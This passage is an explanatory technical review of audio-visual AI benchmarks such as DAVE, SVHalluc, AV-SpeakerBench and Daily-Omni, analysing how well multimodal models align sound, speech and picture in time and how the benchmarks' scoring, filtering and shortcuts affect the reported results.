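It would be better to report how often a model answers "none of the above" on each type of question, since the difference between those rates shows whether it can tell a present sound from a missing one. Averaging the three types equally wouldn't fix the scoring, because a model that always answered "none of the above" would get 66.7%, higher than any model's score in the table.

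### Recognising, ordering and hearing

A model can fail a co-occurrence question because it doesn't recognise the action or the sound, or because it recognises both but doesn't connect them. To separate these causes, Radevski and colleagues gave the models three simpler tests on the same clips:

- **Action recognition.** The model sees one action on its own and picks its description from the four in the group.
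- **Ordering.** The model sees the whole video without the added sound and puts the four descriptions in order.
- **Sound classification.** The model gets the soundtrack alone and picks the sound that is out of place from four options.

| | Action recognition | Ordering | Sound classification | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.3% | 43.1% | 77.5% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.8% | 31.3% | 28.0% | 54.4% |
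| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.7% | 39.7% | 29.3% | 55.0% |
| Video-LLaMA-2 | 55.0% | 5.7% | 91.6% | 36.3% |
| Random answers | 27.0% | 4.1% | 24.5% | 22.2% |

The last column differs from the preprint's version of this comparison, where the column headed "multimodal synchronisation" gives Gemini 2.0 Flash 50.8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 49.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 46.2%. Those are the models' overall scores, which include the questions about absent and wrong sounds. The preprint probably uses them there by mistake, since it gives higher scores for the co-occurrence questions elsewhere.

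The mistake matters because the comparison supports one of the paper's main conclusions, that models recognise actions well but struggle to connect them with sounds. Correcting it reduces Gemini 2.0 Flash's gap between recognising an action and linking a sound to it from 33.5 points to 24.5. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on Ego4D, the gap falls from the nearly 25 points that Radevski and colleagues cite to 21. The corrected gaps are still large, but part of each reported gap came from including questions that test something else.

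The filtering probably further widens the gap between models' scores for recognising actions and for linking sounds to them. Radevski and colleagues kept only actions that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had recognised, which is bound to raise the recognition scores of similar models, but they had no equivalent filter for whether a model could link the sound to the action. They say they left Flash Lite out of their experiments, although the appendix includes its scores on the three question types. It did worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on co-occurrence, so the filtering doesn't seem to have given it much of an advantage.

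The questions on which a model passed the simpler tests give better evidence of a problem with linking. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 54.4% of all co-occurrence questions correctly, and 61.8% of those where it had recognised the action. Where it had also ordered the four actions correctly and identified the sound, it got 65.0%, so it still matched sound and action wrongly about a third of the time. Probably fewer than 200 questions meet all three conditions, so the 65.0% is approximate.

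Radevski and colleagues also conclude from this analysis that seeing matters more than hearing. Recognising the action raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 7.4 points, while identifying the sound raised it by only 0.7. Video-LLaMA-2 gained 13.0 points from recognising the action and almost nothing from identifying the sound.

This conclusion is doubtful, though. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 28.0% on the sound test, barely above guessing, so most of its right answers were luck and aren't evidence of which sounds it could recognize. Video-LLaMA-2 got 91.6%, so leaving out the few sounds it missed could hardly change its average. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between the two and would have been a more useful case, but the analysis doesn't include it.

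Gemini 1.5 Flash did well on co-occurrence even though it could barely classify the sounds. One explanation is that the co-occurrence task doesn't require classifying them. The soundtrack contains only one added noise, so a model can find whatever sounds out of place and name the action at that moment. The sound test may also have confused the model, since its prompt mentions "none of the above" as a possible answer but doesn't list it among the options.

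### How much a model can get without listening

Radevski and colleagues ran their modality ablation on several models, and also tested the sound alone and the question alone.

| | Sound and video | Video only | Sound only | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.9% | 37.1% | 23.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.5% | 28.6% | 18.0% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.2% | 33.3% | 20.9% | 16.5% |
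| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 28.6% | 26.4% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Video-LLaMA-2 | 31.3% | 33.8% | 7.3% | not tested |
| video-SALMONN | 17.1% | 21.5% | 15.2% | not tested |

The wording of the questions doesn't reveal the answers. No Gemini model beat chance when given only the text, whereas a model trained only on the questions in MUSIC-AVQA answered more than half of them correctly. The sound alone doesn't help much either.

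Video alone does help. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 37.1% is too far above chance to be luck, even though the error margins on the ablated scores are about twice as wide as on the full scores. The wider margins suggest that Radevski and colleagues used only about 500 questions for the ablated scores.

The suspected link between longer actions and added sounds follows from how the clips are constructed, because sounds can only be added to actions of at least 3.5 seconds, while the clips can include actions as short as 1.5 seconds.

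Suppose the person in the kitchen opens a drawer for 2 seconds, slices bread for 9, rinses a cup for 5 and wipes the counter for 3. Only the slicing and the rinsing are long enough to contain the siren. A model that guesses between these two without listening will be right half the time, compared with 25% for guessing among all four. If only one action is long enough, the model can find the answer from the silent video alone. If three are long enough, it will be right a third of the time, and the shortcut disappears only when all four are.

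A model can benefit from the 3.5-second rule without having learned it. The longest action in a clip is always a possible place for the sound, so a model that favours the longest action gets the same advantage. Longer actions also take up more frames, which may be enough to make a model favour them.

Without sound, Gemini 2.0 Flash probably did better on co-occurrence questions than its overall score of 37.1% suggests. If the silent test had the usual mix of questions and the model rarely answered "none of the above", it would have needed about 45% on co-occurrence questions to reach that score. That is close to the 50% expected with two long actions per clip. With sound, it scored 59.9% on these questions, so listening may have added only about 15 points.

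Anyone can measure the shortcut without running a model, by calculating how often the longest action is the correct answer. The dataset's loading script on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists fields for each action's duration and for which action carries the sound. The preprint doesn't report such a baseline. An even simpler fix would be to score only the clips in which all four actions last at least 3.5 seconds.

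Gemini 1.5 Flash scored slightly lower overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash but gained more from the soundtrack (20.9 points against 13.7), so it seems to have relied more on what it heard. Video-LLaMA-2 identified 91.6% of the sounds when that was the only task, but it was no better at finding the action with the soundtrack than without it.

These problems are fairly mild compared with those of earlier benchmarks. The Gemini models at least performed worse without sound, unlike the models tested on AVQA.

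### Newer results

The newest scores come from late 2026, when Jeong and colleagues tested two small open models on DAVE's 2,022 co-occurrence questions. OmniVinci scored 44.3% and video-SALMONN 2+ scored 42.5%, about twice the original video-SALMONN's score but well below Gemini 2.0 Flash's 59.9%. The strongest closed models of 2026 don't seem to have published DAVE scores, so it is unclear how far the best models still are from the human score.

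OmniVinci's 44.3% with sound is also about the same as the roughly 45% that Gemini 2.0 Flash may have scored without it. OmniVinci may still use the sound but be worse than Gemini at recognising actions. But a score in the mid-40s is not good evidence of temporal alignment if a model can score that high on silent video.

Jeong and colleagues also looked at which wrong actions the models chose. A model that used the audio but was slightly off in its timing should mostly pick an action next to the right one. Instead, OmniVinci and video-SALMONN 2+ were both more likely to choose a wrong action if it was far from the right one. OmniVinci chose 11.8% of the wrong actions whose midpoints were less than 4 seconds from the right one's, and 23.9% of those 16 to 20 seconds away. For video-SALMONN 2+, the rates were 14.6% and 18.1%.

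The preference for long actions could explain this pattern. The action with the sound lasts at least 3.5 seconds, so another action can have its midpoint within 4 seconds only if it is fairly short. A model that tends to choose long actions will therefore tend to choose a more distant action over these close neighbours. The same preference may partly explain why OmniVinci often still chose the original action when Jeong and colleagues moved the soundtrack, since the original action is always long and the new one may not be.

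The rates also imply that, when the sound was present, OmniVinci answered "none of the above" to only about 2% of the questions and video-SALMONN 2+ to about 6%. Both models might well choose that answer too rarely when the sound is missing, but Jeong and colleagues did not test them on the absent-sound questions.

They then tried to make the models pay more attention to timing without retraining them. Their method runs the model on four versions of the input. One is the original. In the others, the method cuts the encoded video or audio into 30-second windows and swaps the two halves of each window, for the sound only, for the pictures only or for both. If $z$, $z_A$, $z_V$ and $z_{AV}$ are the scores the model gives to a possible answer in these four cases, the method computes

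$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z - z_A - z_V + z_{AV})$$

and uses $z + \alpha \Delta z$ in place of $z$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Swapping only one stream breaks the alignment and also scrambles that stream's own order. Swapping both scrambles the order but keeps sound and picture together, so including $z_{AV}$ should roughly cancel the effect of the scrambling. What remains is the support that an answer gets from the alignment itself. A fixed preference for long actions would be the same in all four cases, so it would cancel out of $\Delta z$ as well, and a large $\alpha$ would give timing more weight relative to that preference.

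The method raised OmniVinci from 44.3% to 49.8% and video-SALMONN 2+ from 42.5% to 45.5%. For both models, most of the improvement came from choosing distant actions less often. OmniVinci's rate of choosing wrong actions 16 to 20 seconds away fell from 23.9% to 15.6%, while its rate for those less than 8 seconds away hardly changed. This suggests the model had some information about timing that it wasn't using.

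The gains are probably a little too high, because Jeong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each model by its average accuracy on DAVE and the two other benchmarks they report. Even with the correction, OmniVinci was wrong on half of the questions, compared with about 14% for humans.

Models have similar trouble with speech. In *SyncRA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped parts of the sound or picture and asked models which scene was visible during a spoken phrase. Before further training, none of four open models got all versions of a question right more than 36% of the time.

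## Can a model match speech to what is on screen?

A siren added to a kitchen clip only marks a moment, but speech also has a meaning, which may concern something that is not on screen. If the person slicing bread says "I'll rinse the cup next", the rinsing appears a few seconds later. "I left the drawer open" refers to something earlier, and "my sister bakes better bread" refers to something the clip never shows. A model that recognizes every word and its exact timing still has to work out whether the words describe the picture at that moment.

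People who narrate how-to videos mostly talk about what they are doing, so a model that always assumes the speech matches the video will usually be right. A useful test therefore needs plenty of speech that doesn't match what is on screen.

### Narration that doesn't match the picture

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SVHalluc*, wrote 2,405 questions about narrated cooking videos. The videos come from YouCook2, a collection with the start and end time of every recipe step. The researchers discarded clips with short or vague speech, such as "this looks great", and people checked the remaining samples. Four of the six tasks test whether the speech matches the picture:

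- **Global semantic alignment** (444 questions). Does the speech describe the visual events in the video? For half the items, the researchers swapped in the soundtrack of another, randomly chosen video, so a voice might explain how to boil noodles over pictures of frying meat. The chance level is 50%.
- **Temporal alignment** (368 questions). Is the event that the speaker describes happening while the speaker describes it? The researchers compared the time of the speech with the time when the narrated step appears. The answer is "yes" if the two are close and "no" if they are far apart. The chance level is again 50%.
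- **Temporal forecasting** (276 questions). Does the narrated event happen in the past, present or future, relative to the speech? The researchers made these items in the same way, and the chance level is 33.3%.
- **Cross-modal temporal binding** (339 questions). Which action is visible during the speech? One option is the step the speaker mentions, which happens at another time. Another is the step actually in view, and the last is a step from a different video. The chance level is 33.3%.

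The first task requires only matching by meaning. The other three require timing, but it is unclear how precise the timing must be, because the paper describes the gaps only as close or far.

| | Semantic alignment | Temporal alignment | Temporal forecasting | Temporal binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.1% | 85.2% | 53.9% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 55.1% | 51.1% | 30.6% | 61.8% |
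| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.7% | 50.3% | 31.5% | 53.1% |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 53.9% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.3% | 45.7% |
| video-SALMONN | 52.1% | 50.0% | 32.8% | 37.4% |
| Chance level | 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

All five open models were at or near chance on temporal alignment and forecasting. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on every task in the table. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

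### Assuming that the words fit

Much of the failure comes from models answering "yes" too often. In the semantic alignment task, Qwen3-Omni accepted every genuine pair but, judging by its scores, also accepted about nine in ten of the mismatched ones. On temporal alignment, it accepted every aligned item and 97% or 98% of the misaligned ones. VideoLLaMA 2 answered "yes" to every item in both tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to assume that speech describes the scene.

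*MTAVG-Bench* (2026) found similar leniency in models used to judge computer-generated videos of conversations. Many of the models had trouble telling who was speaking and when, and so rated faulty conversations too favourably.

The bias doesn't explain every score, however. Video-SALMONN 2 always answered "yes" on temporal alignment but rejected about 80% of the genuine pairs on semantic alignment, so its default answer seems to depend on how the question is worded. On temporal alignment, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "yes" to about half of the aligned items and half of the misaligned ones, so it favored neither answer but did no better than chance. Yet it scored 77.7% on semantic alignment, well above its successor, Qwen3-Omni. It could often tell whether speech belonged to a video, even though it couldn't tell whether the speech came at the right moment.

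Gemini outscored the open models on forecasting, with 53.9%, but it may have done so without being able to tell past from future. Its temporal alignment scores imply that it correctly identified about 89% of simultaneous events and about 81% of non-simultaneous ones. A model with the same accuracy that guessed at random between "past" and "future" would score about 57% on forecasting. If the two sets of items are equally hard, Gemini did no better than such a model would.

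The binding task's chance level is also misleading because one of its three options comes from a different video. A model that sees no burgers in the clip can rule out "grill the burgers" without using timing, and guessing between the other two options gives 50%. Against that baseline, Qwen3-Omni's 61.8% is a real but modest improvement on the older open models. It scored 47.2% without sound and 50.5% without video, both about what a model would get by eliminating one option and guessing.

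Poor speech recognition does not explain the model's errors. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-Omni to transcribe the speech, about 9% of its words differed from a dedicated speech recogniser's transcript. Its estimates of when the speech started and ended overlapped a speech detector's with an average tIoU of 0.88, but this is weaker evidence, since answering "the whole clip" would also score well if someone talks through most of it. Adding a written transcript to the prompt didn't help with temporal alignment, and it lowered the score on the binding task from 61.8% to 49.7%, probably because it made the model more likely to choose the step the speaker mentioned, which is the wrong answer.

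In the two remaining tasks, the model must say whether an object or an event is visible. The event may combine an action from the speech with an object from the picture. The speech is only a distraction here, and Qwen3-Omni's accuracy rose without it, from 79.5% to 84.9% on objects and from 74.3% to 87.1% on events. It also scored 80.3% on events with the sound alone, although the question is about the picture, perhaps because some of the invented events seem less natural than the real ones. The paper's text lists events as a task where removing the video lowered accuracy, but its table shows a rise.

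### Matching words to people, objects and captions

Cooking narration usually has one speaker and a predictable subject. Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-centric Video Understanding Benchmark without Text Shortcut*, presented AVUT, which covers a much wider range of YouTube videos. Its first version, *ACVUBench*, drew English-language clips of up to two minutes from 18 categories. The part of AVUT on alignment has 1,120 four-option questions, which people wrote, in three types:

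- **Character matching** links a spoken line to the person who says it. The options are descriptions such as "the man on the top right of the screen".
- **Object matching** links words to objects or scenes. One question is about what happens when a singer finishes a particular phrase, with "a picture appears" and "a man appears" among the options.
- **Text matching** links speech to writing on the screen. One question is about what the speaker is explaining when "48KG" appears in a judo video.

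The newest scores come from Jeong and colleagues, who ran OmniVinci on this part in late 2026. It got 67.1% on characters, 63.0% on objects and 70.1% on text, where guessing would get 25%.

Those scores are less impressive when compared with results from models tested without sound. In the first version of the benchmark, Yang and colleagues gave the vision model Qwen2-VL the same kinds of question with the soundtrack removed. It scored 62.9% on characters, 55.9% on objects and 69.7% on text. OmniVinci's advantage with sound is about four points on characters, seven on objects and almost nothing on text. The comparison is rough because the questions changed between versions, and if the final set is harder, OmniVinci's real advantage is larger. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, scored between 74% and 81% on the three types with sound, so a model that uses sound well clearly has room to score higher.

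Yang and colleagues plausibly suggest that models do so well without sound because speech and pictures in ordinary videos are about the same things, so a model can often infer what someone is saying from what is on screen. They also found that human annotators favour visually prominent content, which makes the questions easier for these models.

*ACVUBench* also has a task without answer options. It cuts a video's soundtrack into four pieces, shuffles them and has the model put them back in order. Gemini 1.5 Pro restored the full order for 26.3% of videos, well above the 4.2% for random orderings. But it may have done so without using the pictures, since one sentence usually leads on to the next and a model could sort the pieces by their words.

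### Who is speaking, and when

Conversations are harder than narration because the model also has to decide whose words it is hearing. *See, Hear, and Understand* (Nguyen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AV-SpeakerBench, which has 3,212 four-option questions in 12 tasks. Each question uses an event in the sound or the picture to pick out a moment, and answering it requires information from the other. *From Senses to Decisions* calls this structure "anchor–target". For example, one question is about how many people are visible when a man holding a cup starts to say a certain line. The model must find the line in the soundtrack and count the people in the picture at that point.

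Nguyen and colleagues had experienced researchers write questions about segments of 5 to 30 seconds and take the wrong options from the same clip, so recognising that a person or phrase appears somewhere in it isn't enough to answer correctly. To give a human score, ten students who had not worked on the questions answered about 300 each without transcripts.

| | All tasks | Who is speaking | How many people speak | How often a phrase occurs |
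|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.7% | 96.0% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 86.0% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.0% | 81.7% | 74.1% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 54.1% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 34.8% | 29.2% |

The newest model on the benchmark's leaderboard is Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, so the current gap to humans may be smaller than 16 points. Nguyen and colleagues say Qwen3-Omni trails Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly because it is worse at combining sound and picture, rather than because its vision is poorer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell surprisingly little in crowded scenes, from 74.8% with up to two people to 70.9% with five or more.

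These scores are better evidence of alignment than AVUT's. Nguyen and colleagues picked out the questions that people couldn't answer from the silent video. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.7% on these and 73.0% overall, so its overall score doesn't depend on questions that are easy to answer from the picture alone.

Some of Gemini's mistakes were clearly about timing. One question was how many times anyone says "I remember it" before a man puts on a headset. He puts it on at about 8 seconds, but in its reasoning Gemini placed this at about 10 seconds and included phrases from the extra two seconds. In the question about the man with the cup, Gemini found the right moment but counted people who had appeared before and after it.

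A stricter test removes the options altogether. Bai, Wei and Ma (2026), in *HumanOmni-Speaker*, gave models 464 segments of conversation along with descriptions such as "Bob: a man in a black T-shirt". The model has to write down who said what, with times. A word counts as correct only if the model also gives it to the right person. For the timing, they add up the speaking time that the model missed, invented or gave to the wrong person, and divide it by the true speaking time:

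$$\text{IER} = \frac{\sum_{s} (\text{Miss}_s + \text{FA}_s + \text{Conf}_s)}{\sum_{s} \text{Dur}_s}$$

Here $s$ runs over the speakers, and a perfect answer scores 0%. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 36.3% on timing and 36.6% on words, while Qwen3-Omni Flash had 47.2% and 82.9%. The researchers' model, trained for such tasks, had the lowest timing error, 28.5%, but its word error was 47.1%. About 25 points of that came from assigning words to the wrong speaker, so the model had more trouble assigning speech than transcribing it.

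### Shortcuts special to speech

Burnt-in subtitles are part of the picture, so a model without audio can read what people say. It can also tell roughly when they say it, because each line appears as the person speaks. Reading the subtitles is then enough to answer a question about what a man says before another man points at him. Nguyen and colleagues give such a question, whose correct option appears word for word on the screen, as an example of those they removed. They also told annotators to avoid videos with permanent captions. AVUT's text-matching questions deliberately involve on-screen writing, which may be why models without audio did well on them.

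A model can sometimes rely on the transcript alone when speakers name what they are showing. If a cook says "now add the salt", it can identify the action at that moment without the video. The same applies to the judo question if the speaker reads out "48 kilograms", since the model can find the number in the transcript and read what follows. *SVHalluc* guards against this in its binding task, where the transcript points to the wrong action.

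Some questions can be answered without the video or the transcript. For example, "48KG" on a judo video suggests weight classes, and one of the answer options is about weight requirements for competitors. Yang and colleagues found many benchmark questions whose answers a model could work out from the text, and they filtered AVUT by rearranging the answer options. Their reasoning is presumably that a model guessing without the video would pick the right one of four options in four different orders only one time in 256, so a model that keeps picking it must be getting the answer from the wording.

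The picture alone can also reveal who is speaking. If only one person is in view, the voice almost certainly belongs to them. A close-up or a microphone in someone's hand is nearly as good a clue. Bai and colleagues sorted 942 questions about who is speaking into an easy set with such clues and a hard set without them. Each question has four options, so random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time.

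| | Error on easy questions | Error on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.5% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni Flash | 3.6% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 4.0% | 54.5% |

Removing the clues multiplied the errors by five to fourteen. Not all of that increase shows reliance on shortcuts, because the hard clips are also more crowded and would be harder even for a model that used the sound properly. But a low error on the easy set is no evidence that a model can match a voice to a face. Even the hard set leaves one clue that doesn't depend on timing, since a deep voice probably belongs to the man when a man and a woman are in view.

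### Why lip movement is out of reach

People can tell who is speaking by watching whose lips move with the words. A model that receives one or two frames a second can't do this. At an ordinary speaking rate of four or five syllables a second, the mouth opens and closes several times between frames. A single frame may show an open mouth, but the person could be speaking, laughing or chewing. If two people have their mouths open, the frames don't show which one is moving in time with the sound.

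To find out how many frames lip-reading needs, Bai and colleagues trained a model to recognise words from silent video at different frame rates. Two frames a second didn't work, 16 gave it a basic ability, and 25 gave the best results, though it still got about a third of the words wrong on a standard set of talks. With both video and sound, it got 0.76% wrong, compared with 3.63% with sound alone.

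The faster frames also helped it identify speakers. A model with an extra visual encoder running at 25 frames a second had an error of 21.1% on the hard questions, compared with 33.2% for a model of the same size without that encoder. Replacing the full frames with cropped faces raised the error to 38%, partly because the crops left out gestures and people's positions, and partly because the face detector made mistakes.

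AV-SpeakerBench seems to depend little on fine movement. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.4% with eight frames per clip and 73.0% with one frame per second. In a 30-second clip, eight frames are nearly four seconds apart, so most of the model's right answers must come from clues that change more slowly, such as gestures and who is in view.

Bai and colleagues estimate that raising a standard visual encoder to 25 frames a second would multiply the number of tokens by more than ten. Their extra encoder uses only six tokens per frame to describe what has changed, which adds 38% to the total for a 5.7-second clip.

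## How are questions about everyday video written and filtered?

Researchers who add a siren to a clip already know the right answer, but with ordinary footage someone must find a sound, find the pictures from the same moment and write both down before writing a question. *Daily-Omni* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used AI models for most of this work and a person for the final check. The benchmark, revised in March 2026, has 1,197 questions about 684 clips of 30 or 60 seconds. Each question has four options, so the chance level is 25%.

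### From clip to question

The clips come from three public video collections: AudioSet, Video-MME and FineVideo. Zhou and colleagues avoided clips in which someone just talks to the camera, and they dropped videos that aren't in English. They then built the questions in five steps:

1. They cut each clip into three equal parts of 10 or 20 seconds. Gemini 2.0 Flash described the pictures and the sound of each part separately, so that what it saw couldn't affect what it reported hearing.
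2. Gemini went over the whole clip and made the picture descriptions consistent, for example by checking whether the man in the first part is also the man in the third.
3. A reasoning model, at first Gemini 2.0 and later DeepSeek-R1, corrected the sound descriptions using the picture descriptions.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash received the whole clip and, for each sound, named the visible events that happened at the same time.
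5. DeepSeek-R1 wrote multiple-choice questions from the descriptions and the pairs of events.

All the benchmark's precise timing comes from the fourth step, because the earlier descriptions only place an event within a 10- or 20-second stretch. For 100 randomly chosen videos, Zhou and colleagues checked the pairs Gemini listed by hand and judged over 90% of the pairs correct. The check did not cover pairs that Gemini missed.

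The result is surprisingly good, given that Gemini got only 59.9% of DAVE's co-occurrence questions right. Everyday sounds usually come from something in view, so Gemini could often find the right pair by meaning alone. It did much worse when it took the test itself, scoring 62.2% on the questions about which events coincide, although its own pairs had supplied the answers. The later filtering made the questions harder, and in the test Gemini had no list of events to work from.

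The questions fall into six families. The published percentages imply the number of questions in each.

| Family | What the question asks | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Event alignment | Which sounds and visible events happen at the same time? | 238 |
| Event sequence | In what order do the sounds and visible events happen? | 306 |
| Context understanding | What is going on around a particular event? | 193 |
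| Comparison | How do two or more events differ in sound or appearance? | 131 |
| Inference | What is probably true that the clip doesn't state? | 154 |
| Reasoning | Why did something happen? | 175 |

Only two of the six question families, event alignment and event sequence, are directly about timing. They make up 45% of the benchmark, so a model's overall score depends more on the other four. Zhou and colleagues left out counting and measuring questions, which a model can often answer from one modality, and questions that ask who a celebrity is.

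DeepSeek-R1 didn't work from strict templates, so the questions vary more than those in MUSIC-AVQA, but any answer priors are harder to find.

### Two filters

A language model that writes a question from a detailed description tends to include too much of the description. DeepSeek-R1 therefore revised its questions, cutting unnecessary detail and replacing obviously wrong options with more tempting ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then tried to answer each question from the text alone. Zhou and colleagues discarded the questions that both models got right, about 47% of the total.

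One annotator reviewed the remaining questions, checking that each had exactly one correct option, that the stated answer was that option, and that answering required both sound and picture. The annotator kept about 30%. Working backwards from the final 1,197 questions suggests that roughly 4,000 reached the annotator and about 7,500 entered the first filter, so about one in six were kept overall.

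The review took less than 30 hours, or about 27 seconds per question, and the average clip lasts about 43 seconds. Several questions share a clip, so the annotator may still have watched every clip in full. But the annotator can't have had much time to replay clips with the sound or the picture removed, which is the obvious way to check that a question needs both.

### Sound labels that come from the picture

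The third step has a less visible weakness. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Gemini described a sound as a generic impact, but the reasoning model relabelled it as a door slam because the picture description for the same part of the clip mentioned a door slamming shut.

That will usually be right, but DeepSeek-R1 can't hear, and it matches descriptions that cover 10 or 20 seconds. Suppose a door closes quietly at second 3 and a box falls off a shelf, out of view, at second 8. The sound description mentions an impact and the picture description mentions a door, so DeepSeek-R1 labels the impact a door slam. When Gemini then looks for the visible event that goes with "door slamming", it can choose the door by name without comparing any times.

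This correction tends to remove the cases where sound and picture don't match, which are the most useful for testing temporal alignment. A model can do well on the remaining questions by expecting doors to slam. The annotator could have caught some wrong labels, but a person who hears a thud and sees a door may make the same assumption. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the correction changed a label or how often it was wrong.

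The scores are consistent with this worry. On event alignment questions, GPT-4o scored 33.2% from the text alone and 47.9% from the text and pictures without sound. Silent pictures shouldn't help much with a question about what someone heard, unless they suggest what the sound would be. Some of the gain may come from other clues, such as subtitles.

### What the text still gives away

Text-only models scored above chance even on the questions that remained after filtering. GPT-4o scored 36.3%, DeepSeek-V3 35.6%, and Qwen2.5-14B, which was not used in the filtering, 33.8%.

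A 25% baseline is probably too high for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, because the filter removed the questions that both models answered correctly. If both had guessed at random, they would both have been right on one question in 16. With those questions removed, each would have been right on three of the remaining 15, or 20%, if it gave the same answers again. Their scores of about 36% are therefore further above chance than they look.

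The filter lets clues through because it removes a question only when both models get it right. Removing every question that either model got right would be stricter, but random guessing alone would then eliminate 44% of good questions. Reordering the options, as Yang and colleagues did for AVUT, is a better way to tell a clue from a lucky guess.

The clues are mostly in question types that depend less on timing. From the text alone, GPT-4o correctly answered 46.9% of reasoning questions and 44.8% of inference questions, but only 30.4% of event sequence questions. Without the video or audio, it is usually easier to judge whether an explanation is plausible than whether an order of events is.

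### Scores by family

| | Event alignment | Event sequence | Context | Comparison | Inference | Reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 78.7% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 66.8% | 66.3% | 64.8% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.2% | 63.7% | 63.7% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 48.3% | 58.2% | 58.5% | 69.5% | 76.6% | 73.1% | 62.1% |
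| Pipeline of separate models | 51.7% | 53.9% | 60.1% | 68.7% | 78.6% | 71.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 33.2% | 30.4% | 28.5% | 43.5% | 44.8% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern across the families is still informative. The overall score does not show that Qwen2.5-Omni matched Gemini 2.0 Flash on inference but scored 14 points lower on event alignment, which tests timing.

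The modality ablation shows a similar difference between families.

| | Sound and video | Sound only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all questions | 73.1% | 54.1% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, event alignment | 73.8% | 46.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, event sequence | 68.0% | 42.5% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 81.9% | 78.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni, all questions | 71.8% | 61.0% | 57.8% |
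| Qwen3-Omni, event alignment | 66.8% | 54.2% | 47.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 27 points on event alignment questions without the pictures and 36 without the sound, so its answers to those questions drew on both. On reasoning questions it lost only three points without the pictures, because someone in the clip often says why something happened and the model can answer from the sound alone.

Some models can answer more than half of the questions from silent video. GPT-4o got 56.5% right and Qwen3-Omni 57.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 44.6% is unusually low, and even the older Gemini 2.0 Flash got 56.1%. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the ablation that nobody can answer their questions reliably from one modality. A later audit found that most of the questions could be answered from the pictures.

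### A system that never sees and hears at once

Zhou and colleagues built the pipeline in the table as a baseline from four existing models, without any training. Like the process that produced the questions, it cuts a clip into three parts. Qwen2.5-VL describes the pictures, Qwen2-Audio describes the sounds and Whisper transcribes the speech. A text model, Qwen2.5-14B, reads the descriptions and the question and lists the visible events whose timing seems to matter. Qwen2.5-VL then estimates when each event starts and ends. If the interval is short enough, the pipeline collects descriptions of what is visible and audible during it. The text model then picks an answer.

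A system that looks up the timing explicitly scored 61.8%, about the same as Qwen2.5-Omni, which receives sound and pictures together. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that temporal alignment is the main obstacle for omni-modal models.

Their own test of the pipeline gives this some support. Pairing only the events relevant to the question worked better than using no pairs, but pairing every event worked slightly worse than using none, because Qwen2.5-VL often got the times wrong.

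But a simpler explanation for much of the 61.8% is that the questions and the pipeline's answers both came from written descriptions of three parts of a clip. The pipeline also reasons with a 14-billion-parameter text model, twice the size of Qwen2.5-Omni. Its best results were on inference and reasoning, and on event alignment it was only four points ahead of Qwen3-Omni given silent video. The result seems to show how far a system can get on this benchmark with coarse timing.

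### Questions that people write

For *OmniVideoBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people write every question instead, because using a model to write questions limits how hard they can be. The benchmark has 1,000 questions about 628 videos, which last from a few seconds to about half an hour. The researchers chose recent uploads to YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili because models are less likely to have been trained on them. They limited the number of news programmes and documentaries, where the narration describes nearly everything on screen.

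The annotators followed strict rules about wording. They left out details such as a person's clothes or exact words wherever the question still had a single answer, and they kept the options short and similar in style. Every distractor had to appear in the video. The options also had to be equally different from one another. If $S_i$ is the set of meaningful parts in option $i$, the distance between two options is the number of parts that appear in only one of them:

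$$d(o_i, o_j) = |S_i \,\triangle\, S_j|$$

If three of the options are "red cup", "blue cup" and "blue plate", then "red cup" and "blue plate" have four parts they don't share, but "blue cup" has only two parts it doesn't share with each of the others. People often make wrong options by changing one detail of the right one, so a model could guess "blue cup" without watching the video. Making every pair of options differ by the same number of parts removes that clue.

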